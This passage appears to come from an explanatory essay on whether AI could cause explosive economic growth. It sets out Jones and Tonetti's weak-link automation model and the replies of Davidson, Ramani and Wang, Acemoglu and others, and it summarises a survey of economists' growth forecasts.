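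Charles Jones, who developed semi-endogenous growth theory in the 1990s, and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti give a general version of the first calculation. As Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show, if tasks with a share s of total spending become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The formula gives these results:

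| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3, the most pessimistic of the three. At that value, even unlimited AI in 95% of the economy would raise output far less than the nearly fourteenfold increase in Davidson's definition of explosive growth. An increase that large would require automating 99.8% of the economy.

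### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti first used the model to explain the past. In the model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of the switch, so the economy gains only later, as machines keep improving faster than people do.

To measure this, they needed to know how many tasks machines had taken over. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

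Together with official statistics, these figures imply that machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, productivity across the economy (output per unit of labour and capital combined) would have grown 87% less afterwards, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

This account helps explain why a century of automation did not speed up growth. Automation mattered a great deal, but the tasks still left to people kept growth at about 2%. Jones also considers a more pessimistic reading, in which electricity, engines and computers only kept growth from slowing, and AI will do the same.

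The results depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation were half as high, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti warned that their numbers would probably change for this reason. In that version, they put the advantage at five points or more. By March, the figure for private business was 3.6.

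Economists have better evidence that the elasticity is below 1. Studies of how easily capital replaces labour mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. The share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on them. But those computers could take over only certain kinds of work, and it is unclear whether AI will have the same limitation.

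### Slow and fast paths to explosive growth

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Some output funds research, new ideas improve machines more than they improve people, and better machines raise output again. They assume that ideas get harder to find at roughly the rate Bloom and his co-authors estimated.

In one calibration, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. In slides for a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*,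 Jones (2026) raised the projected growth rate for 2040 to 13%.

Growth in 2020 did not reach the 4.2% projected in the fast path, so the path is better evidence about how long an explosion would take to build up than about when one would happen.

Jones and Tonetti also derive a condition for explosive growth that closely resembles Davidson's:

Φ = λ/(1−φ) × [θ_L + θ_K × s/(1−s)]

The first term measures the returns to research. θ_L and θ_K measure how much new ideas improve people and machines, and s is capital's share of income. As in the 2021 report, growth explodes if the result is above 1. The historical calibration gives 0.95 and the computer calibration 2.06.

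If Φ is 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19% a year if the population grows by 1% a year, and at zero if the population stops growing. Assuming 1% population growth is awkward because the United Nations expects population growth to slow. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 would lift Φ to about 1.3 by the paper's approximate formula, which is enough for a growth explosion, but a similar approximation puts that explosion more than 150 years away.

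The condition applies when machines keep taking over tasks but never reach the last one. If they take over every task, growth explodes in both calibrations. If people must always do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. In the historical calibration, all three cases look the same for the next 75 years, so for decades no one could tell from ordinary growth statistics which one applies.

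Jones and Tonetti's dispute with Davidson is therefore about timing. Davidson asked about explosive growth before 2100. In the computer calibration, it occurs four decades before then, and in the historical calibration it does not occur this century. Jones and Tonetti regard the two as extremes and expect a mixture, which is compatible with a substantial chance of explosive growth by 2100.

The choice between them depends mostly on how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks. Machines would need about 41 years to take over half of those tasks at the historical rate of 1.7% a year, and 17 years at the computer industry's rate of about 4%. In Davidson's 2023 model, AI goes from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* suggests one reason to expect a faster rate than in the past: the tasks holding back everything else may face the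 highest risk of automation.

Two published replies focus on these assumptions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between the two camps to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) again disagrees with Jones about timing. It forecasts at least 30% growth by 2040 because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones allows.

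Jones presented the argument to a wider readership in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in summer 2026. In the abstract, he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, but expects large gains only after AI has automated the vast majority of weak links. He adds that the risks could arrive sooner than the benefits, because damage to a single link can cause large losses. In his talk, Jones said he expected AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

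Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), by the journal's managing editor, is more cautious about the medium term. It reports that replacing all cognitive labour, which it describes as half of economic inputs, would raise GDP by 19%. At an elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives 19% if cognitive work is a third of the economy, but 35% if it is half.

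### Can the bottlenecks be removed?

Supporters of explosive growth reply that bottlenecks attract investment. In the example of writing and building, doubling the amount of building at first raises total output by a third. Once writing is unlimited, total output is already twice as large, and doubling the amount of building doubles it again. This gain is six times as large in absolute terms, so businesses have much more reason to pursue it.

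Jones and Tonetti include part of this effect. Firms in their model tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, and rising wages make it worthwhile to automate more. But new ideas improve machines by the same proportion at every task, so researchers in the model can't concentrate on the few tasks holding back the rest, as real ones presumably would. This probably makes acceleration in the model too slow, though nobody has estimated by how much. Extra money would help less where the delay comes from a planning decision or a long drug trial.

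Another reply is that substitution becomes easier over long periods, as firms redesign products and reorganise work. Jones and Tonetti accept a version of this. Their elasticity of 0.3 assumes a fixed division of tasks between people and machines, and capital replaces labour more easily once that division can change. In their middle case, capital's share of income stays near 36% while machines improve, much as it would if the elasticity were 1. But computers' share of income fell over about 25 years, long enough for many firms to have reorganised, and that fall still suggests an elasticity below 1.

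Robots would make the biggest difference because they could remove the limit. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating the first 95% of tasks multiplies output 3.6-fold, while automating the last 5% leaves no limit. Jones accepts that AI and robots together might do every human task, so here too he and Davidson disagree about how long it will take. For comparison, he notes that more than twenty years have passed since the 2005 self-driving car race organised by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring a renovated building, for at least several decades.

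### The hurdles outside the models

*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient by the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, responds directly to the case for explosive growth. In an example close to the one above, AI makes writing a hundred times faster, but the economy only doubles because it still needs buildings. Ramani and Wang apply the same reasoning to research. If AI can summarise every scientific paper but people still have to transfer fluids between test tubes, the next discovery has to wait for that manual work.

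They then list obstacles that growth models mostly leave out. Much expert knowledge exists only in people's heads, so AI may have to learn it on the job. Rules and politics can also block technology that already works. London pays its underground train drivers close to twice the national median wage, although technology that could at least partly replace them has existed for decades. They say that housing, energy, transport and healthcare make up more than a third of American GDP, and that all four combine heavy regulation with complex physical work.

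AI progress has since weakened several of their technical arguments. They doubted that developers could afford another tenfold increase in computing power, and they cited a warning that high-quality text might run out by 2026. AI capabilities have improved faster, partly through better algorithms and reasoning models. The arguments about regulation and physical work have held up better, because better software does little to address them.

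Ramani and Wang also considered the objection that automated AI research would produce a system clever enough to overcome the other obstacles. They answered that building such a system might first require solving many of the same problems. METR's evidence from Anthropic counts against part of this answer, since AI already seems to have sped up AI research without solving the problems of construction or medicine. But the evidence does not show that faster AI research will solve them.

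Ramani and Wang say they don't rule out explosive growth, and they call Davidson's exchange with Benjamin Jones probably the best case against their view. Their dispute is over how likely explosive growth is and how soon to expect it. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* makes a stronger claim in its title, which seems to deny that explosive growth is possible.

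### Estimates and measurements for the near term

The best-known low estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In 2024 he calculated how many tasks AI could profitably take over in the next decade and how much that would save. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports that he found AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or roughly 0.7% over ten years. He reasoned that most of the tasks AI could affect at the time were low in value, beyond what AI could yet do reliably, or both.

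Aghion and Simon Bunel later used a method similar to Acemoglu's with different evidence and estimated a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year. A study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, put the annual gain in output per worker at 0.4 to 1.3 points in the countries most exposed to AI. Even an extra 1.3 points a year adds only about 14% over a decade. These estimates cover AI that does some tasks over ten years, while Davidson asked what would follow if AI could do nearly all of them, so they don't test his 2021 argument. Acemoglu disputed forecasts of large near-term gains, and his calculation doesn't rule out explosive growth later.

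Economists still find it hard to see AI's effects in national statistics. Syverson (2026) writes that no one can be certain AI has affected the economy as a whole, because AI is too new and productivity is too hard to measure. He thinks it plausibly could, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

More detailed evidence from software largely fits the weak-link models. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. People still have to decide what to build, review and test the code, and persuade others to use it.

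If coding and all other work carried equal weight in producing a release, an elasticity of 0.3 would turn a 180% increase in coding into a 30% increase in releases. An elasticity of 0.5 would fit equally well if coding accounted for about 36% of the work. The two percentages support the idea of bottlenecks but are not enough to determine how severe they are. The gap could also have other causes, such as developers writing more code for each release or a delay before the extra releases appear. The finding also comes from a period when AI did only part of the work, so it does not show what would happen if AI did the reviewing and testing too.

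### What economists forecast

The best survey of economists that Davidson had for his 2021 report did not include a scenario with very capable AI. Karger and colleagues have since presented economists with one for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public. Most questions were about the American economy in 2030 and 2050.

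They described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. It does all this as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. These are the median forecasts of annual GDP growth for 2045–2049:

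| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Top forecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Even in the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave growth above 7% only a 10% chance. Most of the economists evidently think explosive growth before 2050 is very unlikely. But the survey did not cover the second half of the century, so it is unclear whether they think such growth is impossible or just further off. Like the older survey, it also had no question about the probability of extreme outcomes such as 30% growth.

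Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how fast AI would improve. Better AI models alone may therefore not settle the dispute, and evidence about how firms use them may matter more. The results call for some caution because only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average, and the economists who did were younger and less cited than those invited. Adjusting for experience and location changed the results little.

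Weak links alone do not explain the economists' answers. Twenty years of growth at 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the economy about 21% larger than it would otherwise be, close to the 19% gain that the formula gives for unlimited cognitive work alone. But the rapid scenario also includes capable robots. Even at an elasticity of 0.3, unlimited automation of 95% of the economy would add more than six percentage points to annual growth if the gains arrived over twenty years. The economists' much lower forecast makes sense only if they expect firms to adopt the technology slowly or to leave much more than 5% of the economy to people.
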